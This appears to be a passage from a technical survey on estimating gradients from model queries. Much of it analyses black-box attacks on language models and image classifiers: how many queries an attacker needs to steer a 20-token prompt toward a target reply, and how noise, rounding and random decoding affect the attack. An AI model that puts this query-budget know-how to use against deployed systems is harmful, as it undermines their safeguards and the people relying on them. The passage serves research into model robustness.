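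Filtering can send the search in the wrong direction as well as slow it. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function of a 2 by 2 matrix with a strict maximum at zero, which remains a strict maximum after smoothing. At rank one and σ = 1, the average update moves away from that maximum along one direction, whereas at rank two it moves towards it. On quadratic functions, the average is exactly the true gradient at every rank and radius. For other smooth functions, low rank adds an error proportional to σ²/r when σ is small, on top of the ordinary smoothing bias.

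They also compared average estimates with exact gradients in 16 by 16 blocks of weights from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. With 8,192 directions, the cosine similarity was between 0.980 and 0.984 at every rank tested. Sampling error alone would lower it to about 0.98 by their variance formula, so the experiment gives no sign of a substantial bias at the radii they used. Each block has only 256 weights, so the experiment does not test what happens as d grows. Radius mattered more than rank in their training runs with two small models, where raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the mean reward by 70% to 100%.

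### Do the conditions hold for inputs?

The proof for Gaussian perturbations works the same way whether the d numbers are weights or pixels. But the way researchers scale initial weights gives a reason to expect the proof's conditions to hold, and nobody scales inputs that way. For example, the length of a photograph with values between 0 and 1 grows like √d, which breaks the condition on the length of the input. This looks harmless, because the length of the input enters the proof only through the perturbations that leave the ball, and their contribution shrinks exponentially in d, which outweighs growth like √d.

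Evidence from image classifiers suggests that how the gradient's length changes with dimension depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length of a vector, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. If each of d coordinates has size 1/√d, the ℓ₂ norm is 1 and the ℓ₁ norm is √d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that input gradients scale this way in a broad class of image networks with standard random initial weights. The theorem of Sarkar and colleagues uses the ℓ₂ norm, so these networks meet its condition on the gradient before training. The growing ℓ₁ norm instead determines how much an attacker can raise the loss by changing every pixel by the same small amount.

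To see whether the pattern survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. The average ℓ₁ norm still grew in proportion to √d. The ℓ₂ norm is at least the ℓ₁ norm divided by √d, so it did not shrink towards zero, but it may have grown. Training the networks to resist attacks weakened the growth of the ℓ₁ norm, and strong enough training of this kind removed it. Those networks behaved as if they first reduced the image to its original size, like the service that averages blocks of pixels. The effect of extra pixels on the bias can therefore depend on how the developer trained the model.

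The bias depends on how quickly the gradient changes, so the theorem needs L to stay bounded as d grows. A bounded gradient is not enough. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) gives a well-known reason to expect this for weights, showing that certain networks become linear functions of their weights as they get wider. The result concerns the network's output before any loss, and it fails if the output layer is non-linear or if one layer is narrow. The attack loss takes the logarithm of a probability, which is itself a non-linear function of the model's output scores.

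Even where it holds, linearity in the weights does not imply linearity in the input. Consider a network with one input number x and m hidden units, whose output is

(1/√m) × [v₁s(w₁x) + … + v_m s(w_m x)],

where s is a smooth curve, each wᵢ is a random normal number and each vᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. This is the example with which Liu, Zhu and Belkin introduce their argument. The second derivative with respect to the weight wᵢ is vᵢs″(wᵢx)x²/√m, and the mixed derivatives are zero, so the curvature in the weights vanishes as m grows. The second derivative with respect to x is a sum of m terms vᵢwᵢ²s″(wᵢx), divided by √m. Terms with random signs add up to something of order √m, so the quotient keeps roughly the same size however wide the network is. Widening this network flattens it in its weights but not in its input.

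Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that a network's gradient barely changes within a large ball around a typical input when the input and every layer are large enough. Their result covers networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, whose units replace negative values with zero. This near-linearity would keep the bias small, and Bartlett and colleagues use it to explain why such networks have adversarial examples. But their proof requires layers far larger than those of any real network. The smallest layer must exceed the logarithm of the largest raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. If the largest layer has 4,096 units, the minimum is already more than 10²⁰⁰ units with one hidden layer, ignoring constants. Bartlett and colleagues also left open whether training preserves the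 near-linearity.

In a language model, d grows with the length of the prompt, which gives the layers that combine information across tokens more to combine. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) studied how much one such layer, self-attention, can magnify a tiny change in its input. They proved that for n tokens of bounded size, the magnification factor is at most a constant times √n. In BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, the factor grew like n^(1/4) on ordinary text and like √n on inputs designed to maximize it. A prompt 16 times as long would therefore make the layer about twice as sensitive on ordinary text and four times as sensitive on the designed inputs. For extremely long inputs, a different bound applies that does not depend on n.

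This growth is a reason to doubt that the gradient of the attack loss stays bounded as prompts lengthen, but it is not conclusive. The factor covers the layer's outputs at all positions together, whereas the attack loss depends only on the model's predictions for a short reply. Castin and colleagues also measured first derivatives of single layers, while the bias depends on how fast the gradient of the whole model changes. Neither the bound nor the measurements determine how that rate varies with prompt length.

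## How close is an estimate made from a limited number of queries?

An attacker can make the bias negligible by choosing a small enough smoothing radius σ, but the estimate still averages only a limited number of random directions. If the loss is linear over the distance of the perturbations, the mean squared error from sampling N Gaussian directions is exactly (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. An attacker therefore needs about as many directions as the input has dimensions to get even a rough copy of the gradient. With a fixed number of directions, the estimate becomes nearly perpendicular to the gradient as d grows, even if the average of infinitely many estimates would converge to the gradient.

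### The mean squared error

On a linear loss, the two queries in an opposite pair give the exact slope u·g, so the estimate from one direction is u(u·g). Gaussian directions are equally likely to point any way, so we can rotate the axes until the first one points along the gradient. The slope is then |g|u₁, and the estimate is

|g| × (u₁², u₁u₂, …, u₁u_d),

while the true gradient is |g| × (1, 0, …, 0).

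The error in the first coordinate is u₁² − 1, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The error in each other coordinate is u₁uⱼ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add up to 2 + (d − 1) = d + 1, and averaging over N independent directions divides the total by N:

average of |ĝ − g|² = (d + 1)/N × |g|².

Kaya and Hashemi give this formula as the full-rank case of a theorem about low-rank perturbations. For an m by n matrix perturbed at rank r, d + 1 becomes d + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r. The extra term is small for large matrices, adding about 0.1% at rank one for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. In their simulations, the measured variance was within 0.9% of the prediction at every rank.

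Almost all of the error is perpendicular to the gradient. With 81,920 coordinates and 100 directions, the error is typically about 29 times as long as the gradient. Cosine similarity is more informative here than error length because it ignores the length of the estimate, and an attacker can correct an estimate that is too long by taking a smaller step. By error length, the estimate is worse than the zero vector, which has an error exactly as long as the gradient but gives no direction to move in.

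### The cosine similarity

The part of the estimate that lies along the gradient averages |g|. The mean squared length of the whole estimate is |g|² plus the mean squared error, or |g|² × (1 + (d + 1)/N). Dividing the average part along the gradient by the root mean square length gives

cosine similarity ≈ √(N / (N + d + 1)).

This formula uses averages in place of random lengths, so it is least accurate when there are very few directions. With one direction and d = 81,920, it gives 0.0035, while the true average is 0.0028. With 100 directions, individual estimates typically fall within about 7% of the formula's value.

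The similarity is never negative on a linear loss, because the dot product of ĝ with g is the average of the squared slopes (u·g)². A small enough step against the estimate therefore never raises the loss.

The table applies the formula to a 20-token attack with 81,920 embedding coordinates. For the last column, the attacker queries the current input once as a baseline and uses each remaining query to test a new direction.

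| Directions in opposite pairs | Total queries | Cosine similarity, opposite pairs | Cosine similarity, one shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 81,920 | 163,840 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A similarity of 0.9 takes about 4.3 directions per coordinate, which is 349,000 directions, or 698,000 queries if they are made in opposite pairs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 10,000 directions give a similarity of 0.25.

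If the attacker keeps N at 1,000, the similarity falls from 0.95 at d = 100 to 0.30 at d = 10,000 and 0.03 at d = 1,000,000. If N grows in proportion to d, the similarity settles at a constant below 1, which is about 0.71 with one direction per coordinate. The similarity approaches 1 only if N grows faster than d.

Kaya and Hashemi used 32 directions per weight to reach a similarity of about 0.98 in their small blocks of weights. At the same ratio, the 20-token attack would need 2.6 million directions.

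### What the error costs in steps

A poor estimate still lowers the loss a little, so an attacker can compensate by taking more steps. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step of −ηĝ then changes the loss by at most

−η(g·ĝ) + (L/2)η²|ĝ|².

On average, g·ĝ is |g|² and |ĝ|² is |g|² × (N + d + 1)/N. The best step size is therefore η = N / (L(N + d + 1)), which guarantees an average drop of

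|g|²/(2L) × N/(N + d + 1).

With the best step size, a step along the exact gradient g guarantees a drop in loss of |g|²/(2L), where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes. A step along the estimate guarantees that drop multiplied by the square of the cosine similarity between the estimate and g. The cosine is squared because the loss falls more slowly in the estimated direction and the best step in that direction is also shorter.

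To match the guarantee for one gradient step, the attacker needs (N + d + 1)/N steps with N directions each, or N + d + 1 directions in total. For d = 81,920, the total is 81,922 with one direction per step, 82,021 with 100 and 91,921 with 10,000. As long as N is much smaller than d, many poor estimates therefore take about as many directions in total as fewer good ones. With N = 1, the attacker needs d + 2 steps, which matches the slowdown of order d that Nesterov proved.

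If the attacker uses a step size suited to the exact gradient, sampling error alone can make the loss rise. Kaya and Hashemi showed this on a quadratic function, where the estimates have no bias. With 16 directions and a step size of 0.3, the expected loss grew under rank-one perturbations and fell under full-rank ones, which have a slightly smaller sampling error.

The guarantee allows for a loss that curves equally strongly in every direction. If the loss curves in only a few directions, larger steps are safe and the slowdown can be much smaller.

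### Choosing better directions

Changing the distribution of the random directions hardly helps. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) gives the error for any directions whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor d + 1 becomes d + μ₄ − 2, where μ₄ is the average fourth power of a coordinate. This is d + 1 for Gaussian coordinates (μ₄ = 3) and d − 1 for random signs (μ₄ = 1). Random signs give a slightly smaller error because uᵢ² is always 1 instead of varying around 1.

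*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) proves that if an estimate uses a single random direction and averages to the gradient, its expected squared error is at least d − 1 times the gradient's squared length. Any such estimate reaches this minimum if all directions have the same length, as with random signs, points on a sphere and randomly chosen coordinates. Directions along which the slope always has the same size also reach it, but drawing them exactly requires knowing the gradient, so Ma and Huang use an estimated gradient instead. Gaussian directions give d + 1, which is about 0.002% higher than the minimum with 81,920 coordinates.

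The attacker gets a better estimate by choosing perpendicular directions, because independent random directions overlap slightly and so partly repeat each other's measurements. If the N directions are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives the projection of the gradient onto the space they span. For randomly oriented directions, this projection contains on average N/d of the gradient's squared length, so its cosine similarity with the gradient is about √(N/d).

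When N is small, perpendicular directions give almost the same similarity as Gaussian ones. With 10,000 directions and 81,920 coordinates, the similarity is 0.35 for perpendicular directions and 0.33 for Gaussian ones. The difference becomes large as N approaches d. With 81,920 perpendicular directions, the attacker recovers the gradient of a linear loss exactly, whereas the same number of Gaussian directions gives a similarity of 0.71.

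An attacker who has already used Gaussian directions can get the same benefit by treating the N measured slopes as N linear equations for the unknown gradient. The shortest vector that satisfies them is again the gradient's projection onto the space the directions span. Berahas and colleagues analyse the case N = d under the name linear interpolation. Solving the equations generally takes on the order of d³ arithmetic operations, and errors in the losses can grow greatly if some directions nearly coincide. Perpendicular directions avoid both problems.

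Coordinate differences also project the gradient onto the coordinates the attacker measures. If the gradient is spread evenly over all coordinates, the estimate's cosine similarity to it is again √(N/d). If a single coordinate contains the whole gradient, an attacker who measures 10,000 of 81,920 coordinates has a 12% chance of finding it and otherwise gets an estimate of zero. Rotating the axes at random beforehand avoids this all-or-nothing outcome without changing the average squared similarity.

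No estimate from N exact slopes can do better than √(N/d) on average if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction beforehand. The slopes determine only the part of the gradient that lies in N dimensions, and the rest is equally likely to point in any direction within the other d − N. The limit holds even if the attacker chooses each direction after seeing the previous slopes. With 1,000 slopes and 81,920 coordinates, the limit is 0.11, which Gaussian averaging nearly reaches.

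Berahas and colleagues used a stricter criterion, that the error be at most a fraction θ of the gradient's length. With θ = ½, this ensures a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. Forward differences meet the criterion with d directions when the losses are accurate enough. The paper's guarantee that Gaussian directions meet it with 90% probability requires about 1,440 directions per coordinate. Much of that number comes from the proof technique, since the error formula and Markov's inequality show that about 40 per coordinate are enough on a linear loss. They also prove that the number of Gaussian directions needed grows at least linearly with d, and their simulations confirmed that random directions need considerably more samples than finite differences. They conclude that random directions have no advantage for standard optimisation methods that need accurate gradients.

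### Could another method avoid the factor of d?

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that for one class of problems, no method based on function values can avoid the penalty. These problems require minimising the average of a family of random convex functions over a bounded region. In each round, a function is drawn at random, and the method chooses two points and receives the function's values there.

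Let R be the radius of the region and G a bound on the root mean square length of the gradients. After k rounds, a method that uses gradients can come within about RG/√k of the lowest possible average. Duchi and colleagues' method, which uses random directions, comes within a constant times RG√(d/k). They also proved that if k is at least d, every method that uses two values per round has an expected gap from that minimum of at least RG√(d/k)/24 on some problem in the class. Getting within ε of the minimum therefore takes on the order of d/ε² rounds without gradients and 1/ε² with them.

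With m values per round, the factor √d becomes √(d/m), which disappears once m is about d. The number of rounds falls only in proportion to m, so the total number of evaluations stays on the order of d/ε². This agrees with the earlier calculation that many poor estimates take about as many evaluations as fewer good ones. For functions with kinks, Duchi and colleagues' method missed the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Shamir, 2017) gives a simpler method that is optimal for those functions too.

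The lower bound depends on the functions changing from round to round. The hard problems in the proof are all linear, and an attacker could learn a fixed linear function from d + 1 exact values. They are hard because each round uses a new random function and the attacker sees only two of its values. The theorem does not apply to an attack on one request with scores that repeat exactly, because the loss is then fixed. It is closer to the search for one input that works on many requests, if the attacker draws a new request in each round.

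It is also a worst-case result, and a particular model's loss can be much easier than the worst case. Attack losses are generally not convex, but allowing non-convex losses only enlarges the class of problems, so it cannot make the worst case easier.

Duchi and colleagues show that a method that sees only one value of each random function needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of d²/ε² rounds to reach an accuracy of ε. The extra factor of d arises because the method cannot compare two points under the same random conditions. An attacker has the same problem when the returned scores are noisy.

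### Noise in the scores

Suppose that each returned score has an independent random error with mean 0 and variance s². The slope from an opposite pair then has an error equal to the difference of two such errors divided by 2σ, with variance 2s²/(4σ²) = s²/(2σ²). The attacker multiplies this slope by u, whose mean squared length is d. Averaged over N directions, the noise adds

s²d / (2σ²N)

to the mean squared error. As with finite differences, a smaller radius magnifies the noise. Noise contributes more than sampling error once s exceeds about 1.4σ|g|.

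The best radius balances noise against bias. For a smooth loss and a small radius, the length of the bias is about bσ², where b depends on the third derivatives and can grow with d. The radius therefore has to keep

b²σ⁴ + s²d/(2σ²N)

small. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ⁶ = s²d/(4b²N). At this radius, the noise term is twice the squared bias, and their sum falls only as N^(−2/3). To cut the sum to a tenth, the attacker needs about 32 times as many directions, compared with 10 times as many for sampling error alone.

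One example is the function f(x) = x₁ + ½x₂|x|² from the discussion of bias. Its gradient at the origin has length 1, and b is (d + 2)/2. The table uses 81,920 coordinates, 10,000 directions in opposite pairs and scores with a standard error of s = 0.001.

| Radius σ | Length of the bias | Typical length of the noise error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
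| 0.003 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The formula gives a best radius of about 0.0033. Exact scores and a very small radius would give 0.33, so noise at this level makes the estimate only slightly worse if the attacker chooses the radius well, but much worse otherwise. For this function, N must grow in proportion to d² to keep the sum of noise and squared bias constant.

Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, found the same d² in a general analysis of noise that averages to zero. They count the noisy evaluations that a descent method needs to find a point where the gradient's root mean square length is at most ε. On the order of d²/ε⁶ evaluations suffice if each step uses enough Gaussian or spherical directions. Their guarantees for coordinate differences and random signs require d³/ε⁶, even though random signs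 have a slightly smaller sampling error when the scores are exact.

This ranking reverses Berahas and colleagues' because the two papers make different assumptions about errors in the loss values. In Hikima and Takeda's analysis, the errors average out over many queries, leaving bias as the main obstacle. Coordinate differences add a bias error in each of the d coordinates, while for perturbations of the same length, the bound on the bias for spherical directions does not grow with d. Random directions can therefore use longer perturbations, which reduce the effect of noise. Berahas and colleagues allow any error up to a fixed size ε, including errors that always push the estimate the wrong way. For d = 81,920, L = 1, θ = ½ and losses accurate to a millionth, their guarantee for forward differences covers gradients longer than about 1.1, while the one for Gaussian directions covers only those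 longer than about 980.

### Repeated queries and baselines

An attacker might try to reduce noise by querying each point several times and averaging the scores. Suppose the attacker queries each point m times, so that N directions take Q = 2Nm queries. The mean squared error on a linear loss is then

2m(d + 1)|g|²/Q + s²d/(σ²Q).

For a fixed budget Q, repeating queries increases the sampling error without changing the noise term, so it is better to query new directions. Hikima and Takeda also prove this for their setting.

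Noise also changes the comparison between opposite pairs and a shared baseline. If the attacker queries the current input only once for the baseline, the error in that score enters the slope for every direction. The noise term is then twice as large as with opposite pairs for the same number of queries, which can outweigh the baseline's smaller sampling error. Averaging the baseline over many scores avoids most of this extra noise. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, build a baseline from samples collected at earlier steps, so it requires no new samples. Their bound contains a term proportional to d(F(x) − c)²/σ², where F(x) is the true loss and c is the baseline, so an imperfect baseline still helps if it is close to the current loss.

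### Rounding and random decoding

Rounding is a common source of error in scores. If a service rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places, each one is off by at most 0.005. If the exact values are spread evenly between rounding points, the standard deviation of the error is 0.01/√12, or about 0.003. For a target opening of three tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of about 0.005. Low-precision arithmetic inside the model has a similar effect. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart.

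Rounding behaves like random noise only if the perturbations move the loss across several rounding steps. Otherwise the attacker has to increase the perturbation radius, which adds bias to the gradient estimate.

Errors are much larger with random decoding, which many services use to choose each token of the reply according to the model's probabilities. An attacker who sees only text can score a reply as 1 if it begins with the target opening and 0 otherwise. The average score is the probability p of that opening, and the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). With p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, three times the probability the attacker wants to measure.

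The gradient of p is also shorter than the gradient of the attack loss. The loss is −ln p, so by the chain rule the gradient of p is only p times as long. If p = 0.1, σ = 0.001 and the loss gradient has length 1, the gradient of p has length 0.1, and the ratio of noise to sampling error is about 0.09/(2 × 0.001² × 0.1²), or 4.5 million. With 81,920 coordinates, a cosine similarity of 0.71 would then take about 370 billion directions, compared with 81,920 for exact scores.

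If the attacker could make the service use the same random numbers for both queries in a pair, part of this noise would cancel. Hikima and Takeda point out that with shared randomness, a smaller radius can improve the estimate instead of magnifying the noise. This requires the score to vary smoothly once the random numbers are fixed. A text reply changes in jumps, so the two scores in a pair are usually equal and occasionally differ by 1. The chance of a difference shrinks in proportion to σ, but the attacker divides the difference by 2σ, so the variance of the estimated slope grows like 1/σ instead of 1/σ².

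## Why do poor gradient estimates still train very large models, and does the reason apply to attacks?

Researchers fine-tune language models that have billions of weights using gradient estimates almost perpendicular to the true gradient. With 30 random directions and 7 billion weights, the expected cosine similarity between the two is about 0.00007. Models trained this way can still match the accuracy of models trained with exact derivatives. An attack varies far fewer numbers, so such estimates might be good enough there too.

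### Thirty directions for billions of weights

MeZO, introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), was an early success. At each step, it makes a two-point estimate of the gradient from a single random direction in the space of all the weights. It performed about as well as backpropagation on a number of tasks and used a twelfth of the memory on a 13-billion-parameter model. But it needed many more steps, and it worked only when the training examples were phrased as prompts, which makes the new task resemble the model's original training.

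*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) extended the approach to reasoning tasks where the only feedback is a score for the whole reply. Its evolution strategy used 30 directions per step for models with billions of parameters, while earlier implementations used 10,000 or more for much smaller models.

The number of directions needed depends partly on the score. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that one direction is enough with cross-entropy, a smooth loss based on log-probabilities, while training on right-or-wrong scores often uses about 30. They attribute most of this gap to how the scores are designed and scaled. If two perturbed models get the same number of answers right, the comparison gives no information. If they differ by one answer, dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores turns that small difference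 into a full-sized step. An attacker who sees log-probabilities is closer to the cross-entropy case, and one who sees only success or failure is closer to the right-or-wrong case.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation. Both methods were used to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 200 problems from each of four tasks. The evolution strategy used 30 directions per step. The table gives percent accuracy on separate test problems.

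| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Testing thirty directions per step on 200 problems each requires 600,000 scored replies over 100 steps. GRPO went through the problems 20 times with eight replies to each, which required 32,000 replies plus the backward passes.

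Small populations may also work only when the model is already trained. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with evolution strategies, they found that they needed large populations, and tested sizes up to 1,048,576.

### Equal accuracy from different updates

In Hoy and colleagues' comparison, training on Countdown moved the weights a distance of 87.28 with the evolution strategy and 1.00 with GRPO. The ratio of these distances stayed between 87 and 107 as training continued through the other three tasks. The two methods' updates were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001.

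Most of the evolution strategy's movement was a random walk. If the scores contained no information, T steps would move the weights a distance of about α√(Td/N), where α is the step size. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, this is 86.6, almost exactly the measured distance. After 400 steps the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.00. This match suggests that the loss curved little in most directions, because appreciable curvature would have made later steps undo some of the earlier movement, and the total distance would have been smaller.

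The random movement did little harm on the trained tasks. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of trained weights in different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the accuracies of the two original sets. But the movement may have harmed performance on other tasks. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

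In this experiment, outcomes therefore converged while the updates stayed nearly perpendicular.

### Small steps add up along the gradient

Random errors partly cancel over many steps, while progress along the gradient accumulates. If the gradient's direction never changed, T steps with N directions each would give a total update about as accurate as a single estimate from TN directions. For 100 steps with 30 directions each, this gives a cosine similarity of √(3,000 / 4 billion), or about 0.0009. The measured similarity was lower, which is unsurprising because the gradient changes direction during training, the scores are noisy, and GRPO does not follow the exact gradient either.

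Updates can improve the model even when none of the individual perturbations does. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Sudoku and Countdown with 30 directions per step. Partway through training, every perturbed model scored worse than the unperturbed one, but the updates continued to improve the model.

This is because each perturbation is much longer than the update. A perturbation has length about σ√d, and the update about α√(d/N). In these runs α was half of σ, so the update was about 9% as long as a perturbation. Curvature reduces reward in proportion to the square of the distance, so the loss is about 120 times smaller for the update. The perturbations also have nearly the same length, so they lose similar amounts of reward to curvature, and the differences between their scores still show which directions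 are better.

Averaging the perturbations works better than choosing the best one. On a linear reward with exact scores, the best of 30 perturbations has an average component of about 2.04 along the gradient. Scaled down to the length of the usual update, it makes about 37% as much progress as that update. In the Sudoku task, Dailey and colleagues found that the best perturbation, scaled down, improved the model but clearly less than the average of all 30.

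They also measured how much one update improved the reward for different values of N. The improvement stopped growing at about 30 directions, even though the random part of the update was still about 15,000 times as long as the part along the gradient. In their formula, the expected gain from an update is roughly

(gain along the gradient) − α²/(2N) × (total curvature).

Increasing N reduces only the penalty, so adding directions stops helping once the penalty is small. But the penalty also grows with the square of the step size α, so the levelling-off at 30 directions applies to the step size used in the experiment. At larger step sizes, a 30-direction estimate may not be able to replace the gradient.

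### Effective dimension

Random movement does little harm if the loss curves in only a few directions. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. One measure of effective dimension is E = trace(H)/L, where L is the largest curvature. E is 10 if the loss has curvature L in ten directions and none in the others, and d if the curvature is equal in all d directions.

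To see how E affects progress, assume that the loss is quadratic with no negative curvatures and that the slopes are exact. The average change from a step −ηĝ is

−η|g|² + (η²/2) × average of ĝᵀHĝ.

For N Gaussian directions, the last average is

[trace(H)|g|² + (N + 1)gᵀHg] / N,

which is at most L|g|²(N + E + 1)/N. With the best η, the guaranteed drop is therefore

|g|²/(2L) × N/(N + E + 1).

This is N/(N + E + 1) times the guarantee for an exact gradient step. Under uniform curvature, E equals d and the factor is N/(N + d + 1), as before. If E is much smaller than d, an estimate with the same low cosine similarity to the true gradient makes much more progress, because most of its error lies in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

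*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) proves that a two-point method can reach a point with a small gradient using a number of exact loss evaluations proportional to E, and that, over a wide range of conditions, no randomised method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Deterministic methods benefit much less from a small E, because they can spend about d queries finding each new important direction. In one synthetic test with 100,000 dimensions and E = 4, a two-point method reached the target in 38 queries, while coordinate differences took 600,001.

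Peng and colleagues also estimated the curvature of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, during fine-tuning with MeZO, and found that E was below about 15,000. A step with 30 directions is therefore guaranteed at least about 1/500 of the progress of a gradient step. If E were equal to d, the guaranteed fraction would be about 1/4,000,000.

The idea that fine-tuning has few effective dimensions predates these results. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a few combinations of parameters can be as effective as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more recent result in which updating 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. These findings show that good solutions exist in small subspaces, a property related to low curvature but distinct from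 it.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the number of curved directions doesn't grow in proportion to model size. They tested 240 random perturbations on each of several models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and calculated the expected improvement from the best of N perturbations. On all three tasks, the benefit of raising N levelled off at about 30 to 40, and this point didn't systematically rise in larger models.

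This levelling-off is weak evidence for a low effective dimension. On a linear reward, half of all perturbations improve the reward, whatever the number of dimensions, and raising N from 30 to 50 moves the best one only from 2.04 to 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, on average. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns arise generically, and they did not measure the full spectrum of curvatures. Stronger evidence is that perturbations with the same σ for each weight still improved the largest models, even though such perturbations get longer as the number of weights grows. If total curvature had grown in proportion to the number of weights, the reward lost to curvature would have grown too, and could have outweighed the gains.

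### Effects on the model's output

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, explain the success of these methods by looking at the model's outputs instead of its weights. Let a be the gradient of one output with respect to the weights. A small step along the true gradient g changes that output in proportion to a·g, and a step along the estimate changes it in proportion to a·ĝ. For one Gaussian direction, a·ĝ equals (a·u)(u·g), which has mean a·g and variance

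|a|²|g|² + (a·g)².

Averaging over N directions divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation is at most √(2/N) × |a||g|. With 50 directions, this bound is 0.2|a||g|, regardless of the number of weights. The full estimated vector is far from the gradient, but its component along any one fixed direction is fairly accurate.

Errors accumulate across outputs. Li and colleagues' bound on the total difference is proportional to √(V log V/N), where V is the number of outputs. In a small network with 50 directions, they measured how well the estimates reproduced how training on one example changes the outputs for another. The relative error, which would be 1 for an estimate of zero, rose from 0.28 with two outputs to 3.7 with 1,000.

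They also fine-tuned models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters to classify sentence sentiment. At every size, training with 50 directions closely followed training with gradients. Li and colleagues limit their explanation to fine-tuning that changes the model's internal features little, and they exclude long chains of reasoning.

Li and colleagues' argument concerns small steps of the same nominal size η, and dimension matters again when the steps get larger. The estimated step is about √(d/N) times as long as the gradient step, so curvature affects it at a much smaller η. Their convergence bound requires η to be at most N/(Ld), while ordinary gradient descent can use steps of about 1/L. The two methods can therefore follow the same path at a small η even though gradient descent could safely use a much larger one.

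### Do these reasons hold for inputs?

The calculation for a single output also applies to inputs. If an attacker estimates the gradient at 81,920 embedding coordinates from 50 directions, a small enough step lowers the attack loss by about as much as a step along the true gradient with the same η, give or take 20%. But the estimated step is about 40 times as long, so the attack can benefit only if the input can move that far without other drawbacks.

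Weights can usually move that far because nothing limits the length of the update. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did and still matched GRPO's accuracy. Attacks on images often limit the total change so that the image looks the same to a person, and random movement uses up that allowance.

Suppose the attack loss is linear with gradient g, and the attacker may move an image with d input values by at most a distance R. The largest possible drop in the loss is R|g|, and an attacker who has tested M random directions in total can achieve about √(M/(M + d + 1)) of it. For a 224 by 224 colour image, achieving 90% of the maximum takes about 640,000 directions, half about 50,000 and a tenth about 1,500. A poor estimate is therefore enough if a small fraction of the possible drop changes the model's output, but an attack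 that needs nearly the whole drop requires several directions per input value.

The averaging argument applies less well to text attacks. Training can make thousands of tiny changes to the weights, and the errors in those changes partly cancel, but an attacker using a text interface can only swap whole tokens. Even if the attacker averages the results of many queries before choosing a replacement, each swap still has to be made in a single step.

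It is less clear whether inputs have a low effective dimension, because the GPT-2 measurements cover only curvature with respect to the weights. Of the two sources of curvature in the attack loss, only the conversion of the model's output scores into a log-probability is certain to involve few directions. If about ten tokens share almost all the probability at each of three target positions, the conversion adds appreciable curvature in at most about 27 directions.

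The rest comes from how the output scores themselves curve as the input changes, and this part can involve every coordinate. In Liu, Zhu and Belkin's example, widening the network shrinks this part for the weights but not for the input, so a low effective dimension in the weights doesn't imply one in the input.

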